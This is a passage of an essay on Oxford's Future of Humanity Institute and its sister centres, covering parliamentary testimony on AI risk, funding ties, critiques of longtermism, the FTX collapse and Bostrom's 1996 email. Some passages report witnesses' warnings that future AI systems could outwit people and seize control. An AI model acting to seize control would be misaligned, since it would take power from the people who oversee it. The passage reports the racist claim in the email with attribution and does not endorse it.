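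Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said and called the bleak scenario "realistic", but gave the MPs a more cautious picture of the technology. Osborne said that ChatGPT, for instance, could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a sticking plaster. Osborne thought machines might match or far exceed human abilities this century, though not immediately. Cohen saw a small chance of such systems within five years and a chance that they would take another 60. Osborne was most worried about an arms race between countries and between companies, and wanted governments to "play for as much time as we can".

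### From the committee room to the newspapers

Most of the headlines were about extinction, although it took up a minority of the session. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* described the speakers as "researchers at Oxford University" before naming them. It also linked their warning to Bostrom's paperclip example, although nobody had mentioned him in their session.

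Press reports stated the warning more strongly than Osborne had. He had told the MPs that if everybody came to see advanced AI as comparable in danger to nuclear weapons, countries might govern it similarly. *The Independent* quoted him as saying, without the condition, that "AI is as comparable a danger as nuclear weapons", and The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* printed the same words. On the website Futurism, Victor Tangermann reported a warning from Oxford researchers that superhuman AI could be "at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons".

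Some of the student's words were also attributed to the professor. *The Independent* credited Osborne with Cohen's remark about machines outfoxing people geopolitically. On the website of Osborne's Oxford college, Mumby (2023), in *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI*, credited Osborne with Cohen's example of the dog and the treat cupboard. Two slips are too few to prove anything, but both are what one would expect if people tend to credit memorable lines to the more senior person.

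Other outlets used the university in much the same way. TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023), from Turkey, attributed the warning to "Oxford University experts", and the student newspaper Cherwell ran *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*. The headline of Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament*, however, gave Cohen's rank and left Oxford for the text. Computer Weekly led with technology companies discarding safeguards to keep up with their competitors. Its readers work in the industry, so they presumably had less need of a famous university's name to take a machine learning expert seriously.

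### What the committee took up

On 31 August 2023 the renamed House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. It sets out twelve challenges, beginning with bias and ending with the "existential challenge". It quotes Osborne several times, mainly on ordinary matters such as the limits of ChatGPT, the difficulty of forecasting and the automation of routine work.

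In the pages on existential risk, the committee noted Osborne's view that the danger was real and that nuclear security offered a model for controlling it. It also quoted Cohen's thought experiment about a button on Mars that was labelled "geopolitical dominance" but in fact killed everyone. Cohen argued that if all countries understood this, none would race to press it. In response, the committee cited an objection that such an understanding would be very hard to reach and to police, and quoted two sceptics about the whole subject. Its conclusions differed greatly from what Osborne and Cohen had said.

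| Subject | Osborne and Cohen | The committee |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of AI | Future systems could outwit people and seize control | AI does not create "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions" |
| Pace | Avoid an arms race and play for time | Doubts that anyone could enforce a pause, and wants faster regulation |
| Law | Restrict long-term planning agents | A "tightly-focussed" AI bill, with no such restriction |
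| International action | Possibly a framework like the one for nuclear weapons | A summit to build shared understanding |

None of the report's 22 conclusions and recommendations mentions extinction, though one is that the government should address all twelve challenges. The official wording of the existential challenge presents a possible threat to human life as a reason for "protections for national security", a more familiar task for a government.

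The committee certainly cited the witnesses, but it is less likely that they were the reason it listed the existential challenge. Between the hearing and the report, the investor Ian Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* about "God-like AI" and become chair of the government's AI taskforce, and researchers and company leaders had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. The committee cited these too. By the summer of 2023, it could hardly have left the subject out, whoever had given evidence in January.

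### Did a small circle have too much access?

Critics complain that a small group of people with the same funders had more access to government than they deserved. The names on the documents partly support this. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a 2014 policy brief by Beckstead, Bostrom and colleagues, has seven authors. All seven gave an Oxford address, two also gave the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one also worked for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge centre and Jess Whittlestone both helped to write *Future Proof* and later contributed to the 2023 inquiry. Belfield sent evidence with colleagues, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* announced a submission that Whittlestone had co-written. The committee received more than 100 submissions, and its interim report cites both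 of these as well as Osborne and Cohen.

Parts of this network shared a funder. Open Philanthropy, which had helped to pay for the 2015 grants, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and supported much other work on the same risks. A minister who consults three members of such a network may be getting fewer than three independent opinions, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru and his disciples. The shared funding does not make anyone's evidence false.

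Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, made a related criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that people who study existential risk could recommend responses that do more harm than the problem, and that this has many historical precedents. They propose that researchers state their moral and factual assumptions openly, draw on a wider range of approaches, and make their judgements more democratic. If they are right, good access to government makes narrow assumptions more dangerous, because officials may act on them.

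The main reply is that committees listen to many people. Osborne and Cohen were two of 24 oral witnesses in the first stage of the inquiry. The others included a teacher, a trade union leader, a police intelligence director, and employees of Google and Microsoft, whose companies had far more money at stake than any philosopher. The pair's worry was also not especially rare among specialists. *The Week* mentions a survey by a team at New York University in which 36 per cent of 327 AI researchers thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. By that standard, the committee did not hear too much about the danger, although it gave the pair the opening session, which reporters were especially likely to attend.

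People on both sides of the debate also shared the Oxford affiliation. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, another Oxford professor, told the same inquiry four weeks later how people can alter the behaviour of systems like ChatGPT. That October the University of Oxford (2023) published its experts' comments on a speech about AI by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. One of them, Matthias Holweg of the university's business school, called fears of existential risk "misplaced" and wanted regulators to concentrate on systems that decide who gets access to services such as finance and education.

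A committee can also reject what it hears, as this one largely did, and the government can reject its recommendations. The MPs had asked for an AI bill in the next King's Speech, the annual announcement of the government's plans for new laws, but the speech on 7 November 2023 did not include one. The government formally replied to the committee nine days later, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

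## Three sister centres and their different ties to a university

FHI was one of several university-linked centres that studied threats to humanity's future. Three others shared much of its subject and some of its staff and donors, so their histories provide a rough test of what a university contributes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) belonged to Cambridge. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was part of Oxford and wrote mainly for other academics. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and left Oxford in 2021.

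### Cambridge and its founders

Three already prominent people founded CSER in 2012. Martin Rees was the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Huw Price held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, brought money and contacts in the technology industry.

Bostrom was a junior researcher when he founded FHI, which gave him a platform that CSER's founders already had. Rees had published a popular book in 2003 in which he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century, and it found readers without a centre's backing. Newspapers reporting a warning from CSER could often quote Rees, so it is hard to separate the value of Cambridge's name from that of his own.

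Sandberg credits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator in Oxford, with turning the plan into a working centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh became CSER's founding executive director.

A Cambridge post seems to have helped Ó hÉigeartaigh much as an Oxford one helped Bostrom. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), David Hulme, the publisher of Vision magazine, introduces him as the executive director of CSER, with a doctorate in genomics, and a caption repeats the job title. The magazine calls him an AI expert, which was fair because he had worked on the risks of AI for years, but a reader wondering why a geneticist was discussing intelligent machines would have found most of the answer in his job. Hulme also quotes Bostrom to him as "one of your colleagues", although they worked at different universities.

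FHI and CSER often worked together. In September 2014 Bostrom, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh attended a workshop on biosecurity at the German Foreign Ministry in Berlin. The centres shared the 2015 grant that came mostly from Elon Musk. In 2019 Shahar Avin of CSER led a session at FHI that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore possible futures for AI. What officials heard from CSER was therefore not always independent of Oxford.

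Cambridge gained a second centre in 2016, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Price was its first academic director. The Trust, a charity that funds research across the academic disciplines, asks scholars to assess proposals. Its grant was therefore better evidence of what other academics thought than FHI's early money, which came from donors and a reinsurance company. However, the new centre studied all of AI's effects on society, from the near term to the distant future, so an assessor could approve of its work without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

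Oxford was one of the partners in Cambridge's Leverhulme centre, which Sandberg includes among the projects that connected FHI to AI engineers and policymakers. In 2023 Cambridge brought CSER and the Leverhulme centre together with a third centre, on human-inspired AI, in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Around the same time, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

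### A more conventional institute at Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in January 2018, according to the reference entry on it at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, gave £2 million, and two private philanthropists promised another £2 million. The founding director was Hilary Greaves, the philosopher who argued against defining existential catastrophe simply as extinction. GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI, and the two shared a building from 2021.

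The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how to do the most good, counting everyone's interests equally, and tried to persuade other academics to work on the question too. It employed philosophers and economists, and later psychologists. By its own count, it held 20 academic workshops. It also ran lecture series in memory of Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, and trained young economists who went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. An economics department could recognise that a student was well trained even if it had no interest in existential risk.

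The advisers listed in the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* include John Broome and Jeff McMahan, who held Oxford's senior chair of moral philosophy one after the other, the philosophers Peter Singer and Onora O'Neill, and the economist Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate. Joining the board did not commit them to GPI's conclusions, but they had reputations to protect, and most had made their names in fields where GPI wanted to be taken seriously.

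The two Oxford institutes had different attitudes to academic convention. Sandberg names "the normal academic game" and mainstream acceptance among the things FHI played down. GPI played that game well. Its final list of publications has 40 entries on longtermism, existential risk and the ethics of future generations:

| Type of publication | Number |
|---|---|
| Journal articles | 19 |
| Book chapters | 7 |
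| Working papers and technical reports | 14 |

A few of these are by outsiders, and some of the working papers may yet appear in journals. Some of the articles appeared in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, which are among the most selective journals in philosophy. GPI's list of books also includes *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill's defence of longtermism for the general public.

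Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, took over as director in 2023 and wanted to make the institute more empirical. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt recalled using studies to try to establish which aid programmes, such as bed nets and cash transfers, worked best. The results varied so much that the programmes were hard to rank clearly. Vivalt inferred that decisions must be even harder in areas with less evidence, and made decision-making under uncertainty a priority. This problem is especially severe for extinction, because there is no past case to study.

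### A critic on the staff

GPI also employed David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticized several of the main arguments for working on existential risk. According to a profile of him by MINT, a research group on the ethics of technology, he finished a doctorate at Harvard in 2020, spent the next three years at GPI and then moved to Vanderbilt University.

The belief that the risk of existential catastrophe is high often goes with the belief that reducing it has astronomical value because so many people could live in the future. *High Risk, Low Reward*, which Thorstad published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023, argues that the first belief usually undermines the second.

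A simple model shows why. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is *r* in every century and that each century humanity survives has value *v*. The expected value of the future is then

$$V=v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+v(1-r)^3+\cdots=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones, which is *v* + *V*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

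$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

The risk *r* has cancelled out, so even removing all of this century's risk (*f* = 1) is worth only *v*, the value of one century. If the risk is one in six, Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, and stays there, humanity can expect five more centuries' worth of value. Making this century safe raises that to six. An extra century of human life is worth a great deal, but the gain is not astronomical, because the same danger returns in every later century.

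The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century but one in 10,000 in each later century. Surviving this century is then worth about 10,000 centuries of value, so removing this century's risk gains a sixth of that, or about 1,667 centuries. The case for an astronomical benefit therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis, the view that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Ord thinks something like this is true. Thorstad examines the arguments for it, including the claim that settling other planets will make people safer, and finds them unconvincing.

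A defender can reply that the hypothesis matters even if it is unlikely. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and the constant-risk model applies otherwise, removing this century's risk still gains about 168 centuries on average. A sceptic would ask why the probability should be as high as 10 per cent, and whether small chances of enormous benefits should dominate decisions. GPI's philosophers published papers on both sides of the second question.

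In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that well-known calculations exaggerate the benefits of reducing risk, partly because they neglect the risks that remain. Bostrom had claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, could be worth more than saving a hundred million lives, assuming that humanity might last a billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. Anyone who thinks this century's risk is one in six must expect the risk to fall enormously before the calculation applies.

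In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad doubts that a self-improving AI would soon become far more intelligent than people, because improvements tend to become harder to find as the easiest ones run out. Unlike the arithmetic about centuries, this is a prediction about technology, so rapid progress in AI can count against it.

Other GPI work challenged FHI more directly. FHI's prize-winning paper had introduced the term "anthropic shadow" for the way observers' survival hides past catastrophes. Teruji Thomas of GPI disputed its reasoning in the working paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. FHI had dissenters too, such as Eric Drexler, who criticised the widespread assumption that advanced AI would consist of agents with their own goals.

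Such disagreement makes the field's areas of agreement more informative. Thorstad and Thomas were plainly not like the disciples of Goldman's guru, so outsiders have some reason to think that arguments which survived at GPI had faced real opposition. Leading journals published both criticisms and defences of existential risk arguments, so a GPI paper's acceptance indicated careful reasoning but did not settle how serious the danger was.

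People in effective altruism at least read the criticism. Thorstad posted a version of the time of perils argument on the EA Forum in August 2022. It has 67 comments and 182 points, a measure of readers' approval, which puts it fourth among the posts listed under GPI. While still at the institute, Thorstad also asked for money for a blog that aimed to use research to improve the movement. His appeal, *Reflective Altruism*, on the charitable funding site Manifund, lists annual costs of about $250 for web hosting, $100 for Twitter and $200 for software that reads text aloud. These sums were tiny compared with the millions that donors gave to the institutes whose arguments he was criticising.

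### Why GPI closed is not public

When FHI closed in April 2024, a commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, called the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) the closest thing to it left at Oxford. GPI closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason in its closing statement, saying only that interested researchers would continue many threads of its work.

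The institute's funding records do not show whether it closed for lack of money. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for its operating costs in February 2023, and later two more grants totalling £2,395,000. These grants may have covered several years, so the amounts do not show how much money was left in 2025. Vivalt had already resigned for personal reasons, and there was less money for such research than before, but the institute did not link either fact to the closure.

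No public evidence supports treating the two closures as a single decision by Oxford to get rid of the subject. GPI went on hiring after the Faculty had frozen recruitment at FHI, which suggests that the two had different relations with the university. GPI's closure shows that papers in leading journals, famous advisers and a large donor are not enough to keep an institute open, though it does not show which of these, if any, had stopped helping.

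### GovAI leaves Oxford

GovAI grew out of a research group at Yale and an FHI programme that Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, set up in 2017. It studied how governments, companies and international bodies should handle advanced AI. It was FHI's largest team by the time it left in 2021.

The two published explanations of why GovAI left Oxford differ. Sandberg, writing in 2024, says it left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy's administrators. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, written at the time of the split, says the immediate cause was DeepMind offering Dafoe a senior job. GovAI could remain an Oxford centre only if he held both posts, which Oxford would not allow. GovAI added that independence had already appealed to it, partly because it expected much less administrative work, and that most of its members were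 based outside Oxford.

GovAI's account is probably the better guide to the timing, because the people who made the decision gave it soon afterwards. But several of them still worked at FHI, so they had a reason to be tactful. Sandberg was free to be blunter, but he was writing after the Faculty had closed FHI. Both explanations could be true if bureaucracy made GovAI willing to leave and Dafoe's job offer determined when it left.

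Leaving Oxford had drawbacks for GovAI, which in its report for 2020 had described the university as a "rich intellectual environment" and said its links with the politics and computer science departments were growing more productive. After leaving, GovAI reported more freedom in hiring, fundraising and running its programmes. It raised $3.8 million during 2021, when FHI could neither recruit nor seek new money. This is good evidence that GovAI's donors did not need a university to vouch for it. But they were mostly people and organisations that already knew the field, including Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* puts Open Philanthropy's contribution by July 2022 at nearly $3 million.

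GovAI's independence also became somewhat easier to question. One reader of its announcement asked how a centre could give impartial advice on regulating AI companies if one of its leaders worked for DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns. GovAI answered that staff with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, and that it wanted a board with no majority from any single sector. When it relaunched in October 2021, Dafoe became its president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel became acting director. GovAI also said it was not accepting money from private companies at the time.

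Its funding raised a similar question. GovAI removed one donor's name from its annual report because the donor wished to remain anonymous. It said the donor was a non-profit whose own money came from outside the AI industry, but readers had to trust GovAI on this. A university can also have awkward donors, but it has rules on gifts and outside jobs, and its reputation suffers if it ignores them. Whatever its exact purpose, the rule that pushed GovAI out of Oxford kept an employee of an AI company from running a university centre on AI policy.

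### Access after the university

GovAI kept publishing in prominent places after leaving Oxford. It says its researchers have published in *Science* and *International Organization*, a leading journal of international relations, and have written opinion pieces for newspapers including *The Washington Post*. Its report for 2021 is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because its researchers published most of the listed work before the October relaunch, while GovAI was still at Oxford or leaving it.

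The centre hardly needed a university's name to gain access to the AI industry. It announced seminars for the spring of 2022 with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Its first advisory board included Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were both on OpenAI's board at the time.

Some of GovAI's people moved into positions with more direct influence than a research centre has. Dafoe led a team on long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. Jade Leung, an early member who remained an affiliate after the relaunch, worked on governance at OpenAI and later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute. Robert Trager, who led a GovAI research team in 2021, moved to a university post instead, as a director of an AI governance programme at the Oxford Martin School. These careers show that governments, companies and universities all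 valued experience at GovAI, but not that any government changed a policy on its advice. The British government may also have valued Leung's time at OpenAI more than Leung's work at Oxford.

GovAI's separation from Oxford was also incomplete for several years. At its relaunch, it still shared a building with FHI and GPI. Garfinkel was a research fellow at FHI and led its AI governance team, Ord sat on the advisory board, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, another neighbour, temporarily handled GovAI's legal and financial administration. Many outsiders must have still thought of it as an Oxford group. In June 2025 GovAI celebrated opening a London office with guests from government and industry, and described this as a move from Oxford to London. By then it had been legally independent for nearly four years and had a reputation of its own.

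### Comparing the three

| | CSER | GPI | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Cambridge | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Oxford until 2021, then independent |
| Main disciplines | Mixed, including philosophy and the sciences | Philosophy, economics, psychology | Political science, economics, law |
| Funders | Tallinn and charitable foundations | Open Philanthropy, private donors | Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and others |
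| Typical output | Research papers, policy reports, workshops | Journal articles, working papers | Policy reports, surveys, journal articles |
| Policy access | Evidence to Parliament, work with FHI in Berlin | Little, though it sent advice to a UN body on AI | Advice to officials, former members in government and companies |
| Fate | Part of a larger Cambridge institute since 2023 | Closed in July 2025 | Moved to London in 2025 |

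GovAI raised millions and kept its contacts after leaving Oxford, so a centre can do both without a current university affiliation. CSER's history suggests that Oxford in particular was not essential, but CSER is at Cambridge, which is about as famous, so its history doesn't show whether an ordinary university would have been enough.

Estimating how much an affiliation helps is much harder, because the centres differ in many other ways. GovAI had the most contact with policymakers and the loosest tie to a university, but it also studied the questions that ministers most wanted answered. It became independent about a year before ChatGPT made those questions urgent. If losing the Oxford name reduced its influence, the surge in demand for advice on AI could easily have hidden the effect.

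GPI and FHI are the closest match, since they shared a faculty, a building and a major donor. GPI wrote more conventional papers and had less influence on policy, which fits the idea that academic legibility and public influence are separate achievements. But GPI didn't try as hard to reach politicians. It aimed at philosophers and economists, so it would naturally have more success with them.

The three centres also depended on one another, so they are not independent tests of the same idea. Tallinn helped to found CSER and later gave money to GovAI, FHI's administrator became CSER's first executive director, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work at Oxford. All three started at famous universities. GovAI spent its first years at Oxford, where it recruited its staff and met many of its supporters. Its later success shows that researchers can keep a reputation after leaving, but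 it does not show whether they could have earned one as quickly elsewhere.

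## The FTX collapse and Bostrom's 1996 email

When people judge an unfamiliar organisation by its better-known partners, those partners can hurt its reputation as well as help it. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had promised huge sums for reducing existential risk, went bankrupt. Two months later Bostrom published a racist email he had written as a student. Both scandals hurt FHI through connections that had previously helped it.

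### FTX and its Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT in 2012 when William MacAskill, who founded effective altruism with Ord, advised him to "earn to give", or take well-paid work to donate the money. He became a trader, founded FTX and made billions. In February 2022 his foundation launched a fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its areas of interest included AI safety and biological risks. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first progress update.

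The first open round drew about 1,700 applications. One reader of the announcement feared that a small team judging so many short proposals would favour applicants from elite universities or well-known effective altruist organisations. The experiments on peer review make that a reasonable worry.

FHI does not seem to have depended on FTX money. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 and nearly $250,000 from another fund, but nothing from FTX. The Faculty's freeze on fundraising would have made a large new gift difficult anyway. The institute's neighbours were more exposed. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023), the Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared FHI's building, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised. In December 2022,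 after the collapse, Open Philanthropy still recommended £1.5 million for the offices that FHI shared with other longtermist groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*.

The personal ties were closer. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had been a research fellow at FHI and had written the 2014 chapter on existential risk with Ord. MacAskill was on the fund's team. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022 every other person in the building seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. None of this suggests that anyone at FHI knew about the fraud.

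FHI's researchers also shared ideas with Bankman-Fried, since his fund pursued a priority that Bostrom and Ord had argued for. That doesn't make them responsible for what he did, but it raises the question of whether the ideas encouraged him. In the online discussion of the collapse, one commenter blamed his reasoning about risk. Donors who care only about the expected total may accept huge gambles, thinking that the worst result is having nothing left to give. Suppose such a donor stakes $1 billion on an even chance of $2.5 billion or nothing. The expected result is $1.25 billion, so the gamble looks worthwhile. If losing would also cost other people $1.5 billion, the expected result falls to

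$$0.5(2.5)+0.5(-1.5)=0.5\text{ billion dollars},$$

which is worse than not gambling. A former colleague of Bankman-Fried's, by contrast, thought that his character had nothing to do with effective altruism and that he had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good. The colleague added that people should give this impression hardly any weight.

The fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said in their resignation statement that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded them, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some researchers at leading universities never received their promised money, while others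 tried to repay theirs before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting (ABI, 2023). Bankman-Fried denied wrongdoing, but a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Some people in effective altruism had distrusted Bankman-Fried for years. In comments below the resignation statement, former employees of his trading firm recalled that many staff had left together in 2018, unhappy with his leadership. Another commenter said that almost everyone they had asked about him told them he lied more than most people, though none expected large-scale fraud. This commenter's organisation still took his money. People who gave warnings usually asked for confidentiality because they feared retaliation, so outsiders could see that an Oxford philosopher was helping to give the money away, but not that others in the movement distrusted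 its source.

### The email and the apology

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old student in London who sometimes wrote to the Extropians' mailing list. During a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that he liked bluntly objective statements, and that the more repugnant a correct statement sounded, the more it appealed to him. His example was a crude sentence asserting that black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true, because he believed black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity as a whole. He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He wrote that most people would nevertheless hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to illustrate this.

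Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned fierce critic of the movement, found the email in the list's archive. Ough reports that Bostrom learned Torres was likely to publish it and decided to do so first. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the message and had apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He also raised the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups, but said it was outside his expertise and left it to others. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening.

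The apology made matters worse for many readers. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that Bostrom had not explicitly apologised for the claim about intelligence and had reprinted the slur in full. An FHI alumnus told Ough that the apology was "insensitive". Sandberg defended Bostrom, saying that standards of offensiveness change over time. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* quotes the sociologist Linsey McGoey's reply that the main problem was the worldview behind the email, not its style.

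McGoey's objection is hard to answer from the text of the apology. Bostrom wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now", yet in 1996 he had said he thought the sentence was true. He may have meant that the email's tone misrepresented him. Declining to discuss genetics is different from asserting that one race is inferior, and a philosopher may reasonably admit to lacking expertise. But Bostrom had once offered an opinion on this subject, and he did not say plainly whether he still held it.

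### What Oxford did

A university spokesperson told reporters that Oxford was investigating and that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty of Philosophy's board stated that it did not moderate its members' opinions but had no room for hate speech, and that it rejected both Bostrom's views and his language. The board's chair sent the statement to every philosophy student, with advice on finding support. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* shows why the email was still a current problem for the Faculty. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a black philosophy student, found it terrifying that someone who might teach her could casually suggest that race made a person less intelligent, and she felt that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its black students.

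The university suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. When his staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, Ough was told that the university refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for Bostrom, as director. The investigation left FHI without leadership for seven months.

The university gave its verdict on 10 August 2023. According to an extract that Bostrom later added to his apology, it concluded that he was not a racist, that he held no racist views, and that the apology was sincere. He returned to his duties. He says the university later told him that the email had nothing to do with its decision to close FHI.

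Oxford's investigators had seven months and, unlike Bostrom's critics, could question him, so their conclusion deserves some weight. Oxford was judging its own professor, which is a reason for doubt, but it had already condemned him publicly, so clearing him was not an obvious way to save face. The extract that Bostrom published gives the verdict but not the evidence. The verdict concerns his beliefs and sincerity, so someone can accept it and still think that the apology was badly written or that the original claim did harm.

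The finding did little to change how the press described his institute. Eight months later, the student newspaper *Cherwell* reported the closure under the headline "Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University".

### The charge of eugenics

Torres had attacked longtermism before either scandal. In *Selling "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) described a movement preoccupied with marketing, and quoted a longtermist at FHI who advised winning over good communicators early, so that newcomers would be more likely to first hear about effective altruism from a source that was "positive, high-status, and eloquent". This is good evidence that at least one person at the institute considered the value of a prestigious messenger. Torres also offered a guess that Ord had chosen his estimate of one in six because it was alarming enough to attract money but not so high as to seem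 hopeless.

In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, traced the ideas of seven overlapping movements back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. They call these movements the TESCREAL bundle, after their initials, and include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism among them. One link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres and Gebru argue that the habit of ranking people by supposed intelligence survives in the effort to build machines that can do everything. They think developers should build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

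Torres and other critics saw support for this history in the 1996 email and in Bostrom's early work. Gault and Pearson (2023), in *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, noted that Bostrom had listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential threat, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than more intelligent people. His 2002 paper, which included this possibility, also said that measured IQ had been rising and that evolution was too slow for the problem to matter much.

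The word "eugenics" covers very different things. Governments in the twentieth century sterilised people by force, whereas Bostrom defends parents' choices about their own children. Critics can answer that many free choices might still produce a society that treats disabled people as mistakes. This is a serious disagreement about reproductive ethics, but resolving it would not settle whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

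The history of an idea cannot settle that either. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but their methods still work. History is more useful for examining value judgements, such as Bostrom's view that failing to develop advanced technology would be a catastrophe. Readers who learn where that view came from, for instance through Gleiberman's related account of transhumanism, may want better reasons for it.

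### Crary and *Jacobin*

Alice Crary, a moral philosopher, thinks the scandals distract from what is wrong with longtermism. She calls the suspected fraud at FTX "a sideshow to the main event" and says her objections are not fundamentally about racist statements by some of the movement's founders.

Crary objects to the method effective altruists and longtermists use, which is to compare outcomes from an impartial standpoint by adding up well-being wherever and whenever it occurs. She argues that nobody can recognise injustice this way, because recognising it requires knowing the history of particular groups and the institutions that harm them. Longtermists also claim that creating more happy people makes the world better. Once trillions of future people enter the calculation, a tiny reduction in extinction risk seems to outweigh enormous suffering today. Crary regards such sums as empty because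 she thinks the standpoint they assume is false.

She also thinks they do practical harm. If climate change is unlikely to kill everyone, longtermists rank it below AI, although it is already killing people, many of them from racialised and Indigenous groups. This is why she speaks of a "racist strain" in the theory itself. She adds that billionaires like longtermism because it casts them as saviours and does not question the source of their wealth. Her evidence includes Beckstead's 2013 thesis, in which he argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones. He later added a note in which he wrote that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first.

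Crary's argument is a good reason to distrust calculations in which the interests of future people outweigh those of living ones. It is much less effective against warnings about AI that do not rely on future people. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths. Crary might object to this arithmetic too, but governments use similar reasoning when they prepare for pandemics. Whether the probability should be 1 per cent or nearly zero depends on facts about AI that her article does not examine.

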